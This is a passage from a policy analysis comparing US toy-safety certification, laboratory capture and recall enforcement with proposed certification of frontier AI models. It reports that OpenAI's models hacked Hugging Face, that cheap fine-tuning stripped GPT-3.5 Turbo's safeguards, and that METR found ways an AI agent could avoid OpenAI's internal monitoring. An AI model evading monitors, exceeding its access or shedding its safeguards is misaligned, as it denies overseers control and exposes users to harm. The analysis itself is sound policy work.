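New legal duties could also add costs. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wanted to add containment requirements for models to the bill after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, as Kelley reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026). Secure test networks would be another fixed cost, and a small laboratory would have less revenue to cover it.

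Open-weight developers would probably find certification harder than hosted developers of the same size. Anyone can run a downloaded model without paying its developer, so the developer may have less revenue from each release to pay for tests. The developer also can't watch how people use their copies, which makes incidents harder to discover and report. Yet testing before release is most valuable for these models.

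### Relying on someone else's certificate

The companies most like small toy makers are those that adapt models they didn't train. Some only connect a hosted model to their own software. Others fine-tune a model, changing its weights by training it further on their own examples. Fine-tuning can cost very little, so a full evaluation might cost such a company many times more than the fine-tuning did.

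A firm that adapts a model without changing its weights could reasonably rely on some of the base model's test results. Using the model in a tax program doesn't add to its knowledge of dangerous viruses, just as painting a toy doesn't add lead to the paint. But only a test of the finished product can show whether the model will delete a hospital's records when it has access to them, or whether a wheel will come off a toy train. Extra tools can also improve a model's abilities, so relying on even the first kind of result requires some care.

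Fine-tuning is a bigger problem because it can remove safeguards. Qi, Zeng, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20. The model then followed many harmful requests it had previously refused. Ordinary, harmless training data also weakened its safeguards, though less. Someone adapting a certified model in good faith could therefore weaken its safeguards without noticing, as a toy factory can contaminate certified plastic by mixing in scrap.

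Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines for general-purpose models, an adapter counts as a new provider if its changes use more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. Its duties then cover only those changes. The threshold spares almost every small company and is a sensible way to identify large gains in ability, but it would miss the $0.20 change that removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards. A better rule would let adapters rely on the original tests of dangerous abilities after a small amount of ordinary fine-tuning, but require them to rerun a cheap, automated test of the safeguards. Adapters that train a model on virology or hacking data would also have to run new tests of its abilities.

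The July FRONTIER text has no equivalent of component part testing, and it is unclear whether it covers companies that adapt another developer's model. It counts the computing power used for the original training and for any later fine-tuning "the developer applies". On one reading, a small company that fine-tunes another developer's frontier model counts as having trained a frontier model, and must publish a transparency report or risk a penalty of up to $1 million a day. On another, the text covers only developers that did enough of the computing themselves. Congress could add a sentence saying which reading it intends.

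An adapter could also lose its product because of a fault in the base model. An emergency order under the bill would normally extend to fine-tuned versions of the model it named, and to new models trained largely on that model's outputs. The adapter would be like a toy maker whose certified paint turns out to contain lead, but the adapter might have no other supplier with a similar product.

CPSC says a toy company can rely on a paint test only if it has records identifying the batch, the test method, the date and everyone who had the paint tested. AI developers could identify the tested version of a model more reliably than paint companies can identify a batch. Software can compute a short fingerprint of a file of weights, and a matching fingerprint shows that a company adapting the model has exactly the version the laboratory tested. A hosted model is harder to identify because its developer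 can change it without changing its name. The developer would have to keep the tested version available or warn those companies before replacing it.

### A product that changes every few weeks

In a 2012 paperwork statement, the CPSC described testing a toy after a material change as "tantamount to recertification". The toy company can limit the new test to the part that changed, but a developer usually can't do this with a model. Training a model to write better code changes weights that may also affect how it answers questions about weapons.

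Suppose a developer updates its model every three weeks, about 17 times a year, and every update needs a 45-day review. If the agency handles one version at a time, it can finish eight reviews a year, so the queue will keep growing. With more staff, the agency could review several versions at once, but many of the reviews would cover versions the developer had already replaced.

If only large changes need a review, the developer can avoid review by making many small ones. Suppose an update needs a review only if it raises the model's score on a test of dangerous abilities by more than 5%. If each of the 17 updates raises the score by 3%, none of them needs a review, but the score ends the year 65% higher. The law should therefore compare each update with the last version that had a full review rather than the previous version.

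The July FRONTIER text defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, where the change "necessitates" a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The definition is nearly circular, because whether a change requires an assessment depends on whether it needs one. The bill gives the regulator 180 days to write clearer criteria. The bill's examples of substantial modifications include adding a feature and opening a model to fine-tuning, but not retraining a model that the developer then offers in the same way. The regulator would have to decide whether such a model is new.

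Urgent fixes need separate treatment. If a developer finds that its model gives out instructions for a weapon, having to wait for testing before releasing a fix would keep the faulty version in use or force the developer to withdraw the model. A toy company that discovers lead in its paint can stop selling the toy while it tests a replacement, with little harm to anyone else, but a hospital that depends on a model can't wait so easily. The law could let developers release a narrow safety fix at once and test it afterward.

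### What a 45-day wait costs

At METR's rate of progress, the length of task that models can do doubles every 3.6 months, or about 110 days. At that rate, it grows by about a third in the 45 days of government access in the September Senate proposal, about 21% in the 30 days in the June executive order, and about 8% in the 12 days that GPT-5.6 spent in limited preview.

METR found that the best public models could do tasks of up to 27 hours. If such a model had been held back for 45 days, a model released on the same day without a delay could have handled tasks of about 36 hours. How much value the public would lose depends on the user, and can't be read from the difference in task length. Many people would notice no difference, while a company that needed the longer tasks might lose a great deal.

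A fixed wait also doesn't slow progress by itself. If every model arrives 45 days late, the public stays 45 days behind. Progress would slow if developers learned less without public users, or had less revenue to spend on the next model. A rule that covered only public release would let the developer's staff use the new model during the wait, which could increase the developer's lead.

How much a developer loses from a 45-day review depends on whether its competitors must wait too. If a company replaces its model every six months and each new model waits 45 days, each still spends six months on the market. The company mainly loses 45 days of sales once, when the rule begins. But if a foreign competitor doesn't have to wait, customers may switch to it during every review.

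The earlier calculation assumed that delay would cost $100 million and that wrongly blocking a safe model would lose $2 billion in benefits. If those benefits arrive evenly over a year, a 45-day delay costs about $247 million. The total cost of certification then rises from $219 million to $366 million, still slightly below the $400 million gain. If the benefits arrive over only six months, because a better model then replaces this one, the delay costs about $493 million and certification is no longer worth its cost. A developer could avoid much of this loss by giving evaluators access before the model was finished, so that most of the 45 days passed before it was ready to sell.

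## Whether a paid tester can be trusted

A toy company chooses the laboratory that tests its toys, pays the fee, and can take its next toy elsewhere if it dislikes the result. A laboratory that fails many toys may therefore lose customers to a more lenient competitor. This is a common cause of capture, in which a tester or regulator comes to favor the firm it should be checking. Capture can happen without a bribe, for example if a laboratory retests a borderline sample until it passes, or accepts a company's word that a child can't reach a certain part.

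Suppose one false pass would keep a customer worth $10,000 in profit, while losing the CPSC's acceptance would cost the laboratory $1 million. The false pass pays if the chance of discovery is below 1%. In general, cheating pays if *g* is greater than *c* × *L*, where *g* is the gain from a false result, *c* is the chance of discovery and *L* is the loss that follows. A regulator can lower *g* by choosing the laboratory instead of letting the customer choose, raise *c* by checking the laboratory's work, or raise *L* with heavier penalties.

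A certificate doesn't protect an importer whose toys break the rules, so an importer worried about a recall has good reason to pay for an accurate test. The danger comes from companies that only want the paperwork and would prefer a lenient laboratory.

### What each kind of laboratory must show

The CPSC leaves most of the assessment of laboratories to accreditation bodies that belong to the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation. CPSC officials told GAO that running their own accreditation process would have taken a lot of staff and money. The accreditation bodies assess a laboratory's competence, impartiality and management, and reassess it at least every five years. The laboratory sends the CPSC its accreditation certificate and a list of the tests the accreditation covers, and renews its application every two years.

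The CPSC had accepted 702 laboratories by September 15, 2025:

| Type | Number | Who owns or controls it | What it must show besides accreditation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 606 | Neither a government nor a company whose children's products it tests | Nothing more |
| Firewalled | 37 | A company whose children's products it tests | Safeguards against the owner's influence, and a confidential way for staff to report pressure to the CPSC |
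| Government | 59 | A government, at least in part | Safeguards against undue influence, and no special treatment from its own government |

A firewalled laboratory must also immediately report any attempt to influence its results, according to CPSC's *Lab Accreditation* guidance. The agency can accept such a laboratory only after finding that it would protect consumers at least as well as an independent one. The CPSC's commissioners vote on each new firewalled laboratory, though the agency has had only one commissioner since August 2025. The rules on government laboratories apply to any laboratory in which a government holds a stake of 1% or more.

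These safeguards consist largely of written policies. In 2021 Peter Feldman, now the CPSC's only commissioner, objected that the agency could do little more than read a firewalled laboratory's policies, according to Product Safety Letter's *CPSC Supervision of Firewalled Labs Gets Airing* (2021). Staff replied that the accreditation bodies carry out more thorough reviews. The commissioners voted 4 to 0 to approve the laboratory under discussion, which belonged to a Chinese manufacturer, but split 2 to 2 on whether to let staff handle its later reviews alone.

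The CPSC also checks whether a firewalled laboratory has a history of passing products that broke the rules. GAO found that the agency does no such analysis for independent or government laboratories, which officials blamed mainly on limited resources. Firewalled laboratories, about 5% of the total, therefore get the closest scrutiny. A manufacturer can put pressure on a laboratory it owns, but the risk of losing a customer may give an independent laboratory just as strong a reason to bias a result.

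### The laboratories the CPSC dropped

By 2024, the CPSC had permanently dropped two laboratories for misconduct, both of them independent. One, Bay Area Compliance Laboratories in Dongguan, fraudulently used another laboratory's address and emblem on about 690 test reports over roughly ten years, according to the CPSC register of inactive laboratories. A Chinese government body penalized the other, Shenzhen LCS Compliance Testing Laboratory, in June 2021 for violations that included issuing false reports.

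GAO dates the two withdrawals to 2022, but CPSC's own list of adverse actions (2024) dates the first step in both cases to December 13, 2023. The withdrawals became permanent in spring 2024. If CPSC's dates are right, Shenzhen LCS kept its CPSC acceptance for two and a half years after its own government had punished it.

Of the CPSC's 21 investigations of laboratories from 2014 through August 2025, 19 began with information from outside the agency. The CPSC returned 17 laboratories to active status and withdrew its acceptance of the two in Dongguan and Shenzhen. The other two investigations began in 2025, and one was still going on in August.

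In January 2026 the agency withdrew four more Chinese laboratories at once, as CPSC (2026) announced:

- Shenzhen GTT had falsified test reports and moved its premises without telling the agency.
- Dongguan True Safety had hidden the suspension of its accreditation.
- Fujian Berton had hidden the loss of its accreditation.
- Shenzhen HUAK had certified furniture that later failed independent tip-over tests, and its procedures for testing infant walkers, bath seats and bassinets had systemic faults.

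A fifth laboratory, Zhejiang RTS, followed in April after China's accreditation body suspended it. The press release describes the January cases as a Chinese problem, but Chinese laboratories would probably account for most such cases even if they were no less honest than others, because 98% of the dolls, toys and games sold in America in fiscal 2024 were imports, and 83% of those imports came from China.

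The register has also simply been out of date. In February 2025, after an email from Amazon, the CPSC asked China's accreditation body about a Dongguan laboratory and learned that the laboratory was no longer accredited. Another laboratory left the program in August 2024, but its details stayed on the public search page for a year. A toy company that checked the official list could have hired a laboratory that no longer qualified.

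At least seven laboratories have lost their CPSC acceptance for cause, equal to about 1% of the number accepted in 2025. This figure doesn't show whether the industry is mostly honest or badly policed, because it depends on both how many laboratories cheat and how likely they are to be caught. If 35 laboratories were cheating at any one time and each had a 2% chance of being caught in a year, the CPSC would catch about seven in a decade. It would also catch about seven if only seven were cheating at any one time and each had a 10% chance.

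Violations in certified products can't show whether a paid laboratory is trustworthy either, because a factory can change its materials after an honest test, or a company can send the laboratory better samples than the toys it sells. Comparing laboratories would help, and the CPSC's 2018 certificate study linked some of them to higher violation rates. The agency has agreed to make regular comparisons using the new electronic certificates, according to Product Safety Letter's *CPSC Tells GAO It Will Have Plan for E-Filing Oversight* (2026).

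A regulator would have to treat inspection results as a reason to investigate a laboratory, not as proof of wrongdoing, because some ordinary laboratories will have bad results by chance. Suppose inspectors examine 50 certified shipments from each laboratory and the normal violation rate is 6%, as in the 2018 study. An ordinary laboratory should have about three shipments with violations, and has slightly less than a 1% chance of eight or more. Among 702 laboratories, six or seven ordinary ones would reach eight by chance.

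### What happened when auditors stopped depending on their clients

The best experiment on paid testers studied pollution audits rather than toy tests. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996 Gujarat had required heavily polluting plants to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the regulator.

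Gujarat had sensible safeguards against capture. Auditors had to requalify every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, and a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

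The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers left 240 under the old system and made four changes for the other 233:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20% of the readings, without warning.
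- In the second year, they paid auditors according to accuracy. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also re-checked some plants audited under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of those plants met the limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot in smoke, but 59% of the engineers' readings exceeded it. The auditors' numbers clustered suspiciously just below the limit, with 73% of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% in the re-checks.

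Across all the pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed compliance. The new system cut that share by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution at the plants under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The plants responded by cutting average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. Plant owners had reason to worry about an honest report, because the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants in the year before the trial. In 2015 Gujarat began using software to assign auditors at random across the state, so neither officials nor auditors could choose who audited a plant.

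Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they couldn't measure the effect of each one separately. They argue that the changes depend on each other. A plant could still bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody re-checked the readings. Even with some re-checks, a lenient auditor would keep attracting clients if plants could still choose their auditors.

American toy testing resembles Gujarat's old pollution-audit system in that the company chooses and pays the tester. But a false toy report is easier to expose, because anyone can buy the same toy and measure its lead, whereas smoke can't be measured once it has dispersed. We therefore can't infer much from the Gujarat trial about how many toy laboratories cheat. The trial does show that requiring qualifications, rotating testers and threatening to decertify them can fail to keep testers honest when the company being tested still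 decides whether to hire them again.

### The few evaluators of frontier models

A toy laboratory with 1,000 customers who pay equal amounts would lose 0.1% of its revenue if one left. An AI evaluator with four such customers would lose 25%. However, a developer that dropped a well-known evaluator would attract more attention than a toy company that changed laboratories.

The nonprofit METR is the clearest example of how small this market is. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single exercise. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to the models' raw written reasoning.

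Anthropic went further in the autumn, when it announced "employee-like access" for a METR team in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees received Anthropic equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

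METR took no payment from Anthropic for assessing how much AI was speeding up the company's research, though it received free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews. That is roughly half a year's work for one person, far more than a visit to a polluting plant but little compared with Anthropic's own work.

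An evaluator can lose access as well as money. A laboratory can test a toy without the manufacturer's internal data, but METR couldn't have done this work without Anthropic's, and Anthropic invited it in voluntarily. An evaluator that expects to need access again has some reason to soften its criticism.

METR has still disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This is some evidence of independence, though a mild disagreement about a threshold harms a developer much less than a finding that its model is unsafe.

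The redactions are a bigger problem. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers, which is reasonable. METR could publish its main conclusions freely and list the important evidence it couldn't discuss, but readers have to trust its judgment because they can't check most of the evidence behind it. A law could let a regulator read the full version, so that at least one outsider could check it.

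In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, November 2026). A delay matters most just before a release, because a warning published a month later can't help anyone decide whether to use the model at launch.

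METR has criticized OpenAI too. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), it described several ways an AI agent could avoid the company's monitoring. It also reported that when the tests began, OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model is trained by trial and error. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all such runs for its most capable models.

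The evaluators' other interests also need watching. Anthropic's stated criteria rule out evaluators that hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it. One of Anthropic's evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, also has a partnership with it to bring Claude models to large businesses. Accenture is far too big to depend on that income, but the staff who run the partnership may depend on it. METR and Transluce are nonprofits, whereas Goodfire is a company whose investors include Anthropic. Goodfire assesses a direct competitor of Anthropic, which might make it too harsh rather than too lenient.

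### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators rely on employees to tell them where to look. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

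The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company can have a legitimate rule about confidential information, and an employee can break it while trying to help an evaluator. Without the investigation's findings, outsiders can't tell whether the rule was reasonable or whether OpenAI applied it fairly. Whoever is right, other employees may become more cautious with evaluators because three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute involving an evaluator.

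The rules on firewalled toy laboratories suggest a partial remedy. Laboratory staff must be able to report pressure confidentially to the CPSC, not just to their employer. An AI law could likewise specify what employees may tell an accredited evaluator and protect those who disclose it, while still letting a company punish someone who sends its secrets to a competitor.

### Government evaluators

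A government evaluator doesn't need the developer's next contract. It can also employ people with access to secret information about biological and nuclear weapons, which few private evaluators have. But it depends on politicians for its budget, its leadership and often its instructions.

President Trump removed the CPSC's three Democratic commissioners in May 2025, and the Supreme Court let the removals take effect that July while the commissioners' lawsuit continued. The president's 2026 budget also proposed moving the agency's work into the Department of Health and Human Services, according to GAO. A company that disliked a CPSC decision would now have to win over one commissioner instead of a majority of five.

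CAISI's parent, the Commerce Department, also promotes American business. In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to examine Chinese models for agreement with Communist Party talking points. The results may be worth knowing, but officials who choose which models an evaluator tests can also steer it away from a company they favor. A future administration could use the same power against a company it dislikes.

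A government evaluator may also train people and then lose them to the firms it tests, because AI companies pay experienced researchers much more than federal salary scales allow. Staff who hope to work for those firms have a reason to be lenient, even though no developer pays them. Even an honest agency leaves work undone when it is understaffed, as the CPSC did when it missed its lead reviews and failed to compare laboratories.

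Private evaluators can hire faster than government ones and are less affected by elections. Since the two face different pressures, using both would make it harder for one company or one president to control the result. Government staff could do the weapons testing and re-check a sample of the private evaluators' other work. Britain's AI Security Institute, which also tests American models, offers another check because neither the developers nor the White House funds it.

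### Which Gujarat remedies could work with so few clients

The FRONTIER Act would require each of the largest developers to "retain" a licensed verifier. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's office's summary of the July text, the verifier could see unredacted material at any time, and GAO would report to Congress each year on whether verifiers were independent of the industry. But a developer that retains a verifier would normally choose and pay it, as plants did in Gujarat before the trial. The companies that promised the White House they would hire auditors by December 31 would normally choose and pay theirs too.

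Paying verifiers from a common pool would be the easiest remedy to copy. A regulator could charge developers according to their spending on AI and pay verifiers a fixed rate. If assessments cost $20 million a year and five companies paid equal shares, each would owe $4 million, and none could save money by finding a cheaper or friendlier verifier. The payments would have to be compulsory, since a voluntary pool would lose a fifth of its income if one company left.

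Assigning verifiers would also work, but not by a simple lottery. With four qualified verifiers, a random draw might give a developer one that has ties to a competitor or lacks the skills for that model. A regulator could first exclude unsuitable verifiers and then draw from the rest. It would also need strict secrecy rules, because the same few people would see several competitors' plans. A verifier might still hope for consulting work or a job from a developer it expected to deal with again, so the law should restrict both.

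Five developers with two assessments a year would produce ten assessments, so re-checking 20% of them would cover only two. It would be better to repeat a random fifth of the individual tests within every assessment. If a verifier had falsified *k* results, the chance of re-checking at least one would be 1 − 0.8^*k*, or about 89% for ten false results. Developers would have to keep the tested version available, and the second team would have to run each test enough times to account for variation in the model's answers.

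This works for measurable results, such as whether a model can break into a practice network. It works much less well for a verifier's opinion that a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, because a second opinion doesn't establish the correct answer. For the same reason, bonuses for accuracy are the hardest Gujarat remedy to copy. A regulator could pay more for results that others reproduce, but if it paid for agreement on matters of judgment, verifiers might try to guess what the second team would write.

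## How well enforcement works after release

Recalls fix or remove only a small share of the dangerous children's products that families already own. In the 34 recalls from 2022 with usable data, companies fixed, replaced or took back an average of 22% of the products in consumers' hands, according to Kids In Danger's *Recall Reality* (2024). An AI developer can withdraw a hosted model from every user at once but cannot withdraw an open-weight model. In both industries, the government often depends on companies to report problems promptly, which some fail to do.

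### From a complaint to a recall

A company must tell the CPSC immediately if it has good reason to think that a product breaks a safety rule, has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or poses an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. Federal regulations define "immediately" as within 24 hours. A company that isn't sure may investigate first, normally for up to ten working days. A company that waits for an injury before reporting breaks the law.

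The CPSC's next step depends on whether a binding rule covers the danger. If the paint on a wooden train contains 300 ppm of lead, a measurement proves the violation. If the train has a dangerous defect that no rule covers, CPSC staff have to gather evidence that it creates a substantial risk of injury. GAO found that defect cases are generally more complex for this reason. Staff open a case, weigh the evidence, negotiate a plan with the company, monitor the recall and close the case when they are satisfied. A company can shorten the process by offering to start a recall within 20 working days. Staff then skip the formal finding that the product is dangerous.

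Mandatory standards help enforcement as well as testing. With a legal limit on lead, an inspector can settle in an afternoon whether a product contains too much, which might otherwise take months of argument.

Companies agree to the vast majority of recalls. If a company refuses, the CPSC can bring a case before an administrative judge, and the company can appeal to the commissioners and then the courts. In July 2021 the agency filed a complaint against Amazon over more than 400,000 products that outside sellers had sold through its warehouses, including children's sleepwear that failed flammability tests. The commissioners issued their final order in January 2025, and Amazon sued in federal court in Maryland two months later. On November 25, 2026, more than five years after filing the complaint, the agency welcomed a ruling from that court in what it called a landmark e-commerce case (CPSC,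 2026).

While a case like this continues, the CPSC can warn the public. The agency says it issued a record 542 recalls and warnings in 2025, up 32% from the year before. If Product Safety Letter's count of 422 recalls is right, more than a fifth of the total were warnings. A warning tells parents to stop using a product, but it doesn't get them a refund.

The CPSC can't always name a product when it warns the public. Under Section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act, it must normally give a company at least 15 days to comment before publishing information that identifies the company, and take reasonable steps to make sure the information is accurate and fair. Stricter limits apply to publishing what companies report about their own defects. The law protects companies from false accusations, but it also kept the agency from naming the Rock 'n Play when the agency warned parents about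 inclined sleepers in 2018.

### What happens to products already in homes

The CPSC's own figures look better than those from Kids In Danger. *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report* (Williams, 2018) gave a correction rate of 65% for 865 closed cases from fiscal 2014 to 2016. But that rate includes stock that manufacturers, distributors and shops still held, which is easy to retrieve. The agency's slides for the same workshop put the rate for products already with consumers at only about 6%.

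Kids In Danger's 22% figure comes from an unrepresentative group of recalls. The organization requested records on 96 recalls and received at least nine months of accurate data for only 34. Companies had used Section 6(b) to block the records on 23 others, which were much larger on average and had more reported incidents per recall. One covered 2.2 million MamaRoo baby swings and rockers. The average also gives a recall of 84 toys the same weight as a recall of a million.

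Consumers also stop using more recalled products than companies take back, because many parents throw away a cheap toy instead of mailing it in for a $5 refund. In a study of 32 recalls, CPSC reported that about 25% of the people believed to be using a recalled product contacted the company, and that correction rates probably understate how well the notices worked. Kids In Danger's conclusion that 78% of the recalled products stay with consumers is therefore too pessimistic, but nobody knows by how much. GAO found that only 61% of companies had filed their required monthly progress reports more than three-quarters of the time.

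Let *u* be the share of a product's total harm that is still to come when a recall begins, and *c* the share of the products that the recall gets out of use. If every unit is equally dangerous, the share of harm that the recall prevents is:

*r* = *u* × *c*

If half the harm is still to come (*u* = 0.5) and 22% of the products go out of use (*c* = 0.22), the recall prevents 11% of the harm. If another 30% of owners throw the product away without telling the company, it prevents 26%. Direct notice to buyers raises *c* more than anything else companies have tried, but a company can write only to buyers whose addresses it has. Earlier reports raise *u* because the recall can start sooner.

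### Fines for reporting late

In August 2026 the treadmill company Johnson Health Tech Trading agreed to pay $16.875 million for failing to report a defect promptly, according to CPSC's *Johnson Health Tech Trading Agrees to Pay $16.875 Million Civil Penalty* (2026). Between March 2018 and October 2022, the company received at least 874 reports of treadmills that unexpectedly sped up, slowed down or stopped, including 71 reports of injuries. It changed its production twice to reduce the problem, so it must have known about the defect. The recall came more than four and a half years after the first of those reports, and the fine came almost four years after the recall.

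The fine, which the CPSC has provisionally accepted, is about $19,000 per report and close to the legal maximum of $17.15 million for a related series of violations. But related Johnson companies had already paid $3 million in 2015 and shared a $500,000 penalty with another firm in 2005, both for reporting failures, and these smaller fines evidently did not end the failures. Feldman (2026), in *Statement of Acting Chairman Peter A. Feldman on $16.875 Million Civil Penalty*, called the company a repeat offender.

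Peloton paid $19.065 million in 2023 for failing to report that its Tread+ treadmill could trap people and for distributing recalled machines, according to CPSC's *Peloton Agrees to Pay $19 Million Civil Penalty* (2023). The penalty could exceed the usual maximum because CPSC treated these as two separate violations. That was about two and a half days of Peloton's revenue that year.

Prison is a stronger threat to executives than a fine their company pays. The CPSIA raised the maximum sentence for knowing and willful violations to five years. In 2023 a jury convicted two executives of an American distributor of Gree dehumidifiers for failing to report that the machines could catch fire, and in 2025 a judge sentenced each to more than three years in prison. They were the first individuals convicted of failing to report under the product safety law, which was then half a century old.

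### Someone has to check the certificates

Compulsory testing still needs enforcement, because an importer can skip the test and ship the toys anyway. About 140 million shipments of children's products entered the United States in fiscal 2024, according to GAO. That year the CPSC examined 51,893 shipments of consumer products at ports, plus 13,966 low-value parcels. In August 2025 it had staff at 23 of the country's 328 ports.

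Even if every examination had involved a children's product, the CPSC would have examined only about one in 2,100 of the 140 million shipments. About 137 million of them were low-value parcels, of which it examined at most one in 9,800. It examined at most one in 58 of the remaining three million or so.

A seller who mails 1,000 toys one at a time therefore has about a 10% chance that inspectors open even one parcel. Skipping a $2,000 laboratory test saves money on average unless getting caught costs more than about $20,000, and losing one parcel costs far less than that. A seller abroad may also have little reason to fear an American fine. Inspectors choose suspicious shipments instead of picking at random, which raises the risk for known offenders, but a new seller has no record to arouse suspicion.

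Electronic filing of certificates is supposed to help inspectors choose which shipments to examine. The CPSC used to collect certificates only after staff had picked a shipment, as its Federal Register (2025) notice explains. Filing became compulsory on July 8, 2026, as planned, according to CPSC (2026). Goods that pass through foreign-trade zones, which are outside US customs territory for duty purposes, follow in January 2027. Low-value parcels are not exempt.

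The CPSC has so far enforced the filing rule gently. Its *eFiling Frequently Asked Questions* states that the agency does not intend to ask customs to refuse a shipment solely because the certificate data are missing. Instead, the customs system sends a warning, and the CPSC can raise the shipment's risk score. As of late July, the system was still accepting entries without the data, according to the customs broker GHY's *CPSC eFiling Now Live (PGA Message Set Clarifications)* (2026). The CPSC does not appear to have published figures on how many importers comply.

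Enforcing the rules gently at first is reasonable with a new computer system, and knowing that a certificate is missing is useful, since missing certificates predicted violations well in the 2018 study. But importers must provide only the laboratory's name and the test date, not the test report, so a dishonest importer could name a respectable laboratory that never tested the toy. Legislators writing AI rules could avoid this by requiring the evaluator to send its results directly to the regulator, with a digital fingerprint of the model it tested. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, the regulator could check every certificate.

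The CPSC will have fewer people to follow up on what it learns. CBS News' *A mom pushed for a toy regulation after her baby died* reports that the agency has lost key leaders and staff over the past year, and that two former commissioners say the losses are hurting consumers.

### Magnets, with and without a rule

The regulation of high-powered magnets shows what happens when a regulator moves from lawsuits to a binding rule, loses the rule, and then gets it back. Around 2009, companies began selling sets of small, very strong magnetic balls as desk toys for adults. If a child swallows two or more, the magnets can pull together through the walls of the intestine and tear or block it.

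The CPSC relied on enforcement first. In 2012 most sellers agreed to stop selling the magnets, but the makers of Buckyballs and Zen Magnets refused, and the agency brought cases against both. The Buckyballs company dissolved that December. In 2014 its former chief executive, Craig Zucker, agreed to put $375,000 toward refunds, though the CPSC had estimated that a full recall would cost $57 million. Zen Magnets contested its case and did not recall its magnets until August 2021, nine years after the complaint.

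Meanwhile, the CPSC wrote a rule that took effect in April 2015. It required any magnet in such a set that fit inside the small-parts cylinder to be weak, with a magnetic strength index below 50. The index is the square of the field strength at the magnet's surface, in kilogauss, multiplied by the area of the pole in square millimeters. In November 2016 a federal appeals court threw the rule out because the agency had not adequately explained its findings on injuries and costs. The CPSC says its new rule, issued in September 2022, covers magnets sold for entertainment, jewelry, mental stimulation or stress relief.

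Michael Flaherty and colleagues, in *Pediatric Magnet Ingestions After Federal Rule Changes* (2021), estimated how many children went to American emergency rooms after swallowing magnets:

| Period | Visits per 100,000 children a year | What the CPSC was doing |
|---|---|---|
| 2009–2012 | 3.58 | Little at first, then recalls and lawsuits |
| 2013–2016 | 2.83 | Lawsuits throughout, with a rule from April 2015 |
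| 2017–2019 | 5.16 | Case-by-case enforcement without the rule |

The rate fell by about a fifth when most of the magnets left the market and rose by 82% when they came back. Leah Middelberg and colleagues found a similar rise in calls to poison centers in *Magnet Injuries in Children* (2021). Of 5,738 cases from 2008 to 2019, 39% occurred in the last two years, compared with the 17% that an even spread would give.

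Emergency-room records often omit the kind of magnet a child swallowed, so both rises may include injuries from refrigerator magnets and broken toys. The appeals court had criticized the CPSC's evidence for much the same reason. The emergency-room figures are also estimates from a sample of hospitals, and doctors and parents may have become more alert to the danger. The rate after 2016 was higher than before the CPSC acted, so something else probably changed too, such as how much people shopped online.

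Either the lawsuits or the rule could have caused the first fall, because the lawsuits started almost three years before the rule. The later rise is better evidence that the rule worked, because the CPSC still had all its enforcement powers after 2016. But it had to prove its case against each seller separately, and new sellers could start faster than it could sue them. Neither study covers the years after the 2022 rule. The agency has since issued many warnings about illegal magnets from online sellers, so a rule doesn't stop every seller.

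The magnet case is better evidence about fixed limits than about outside testing, because the 2022 rule requires laboratory tests only for children's products, while companies can themselves certify magnets for adults. The closest parallel in AI is an order against one developer, such as the June letter that forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and Fable. After such an order, a competitor's model with the same weakness could stay on the market until the government acted again, whereas a general rule would cover both models.

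### Hosted models

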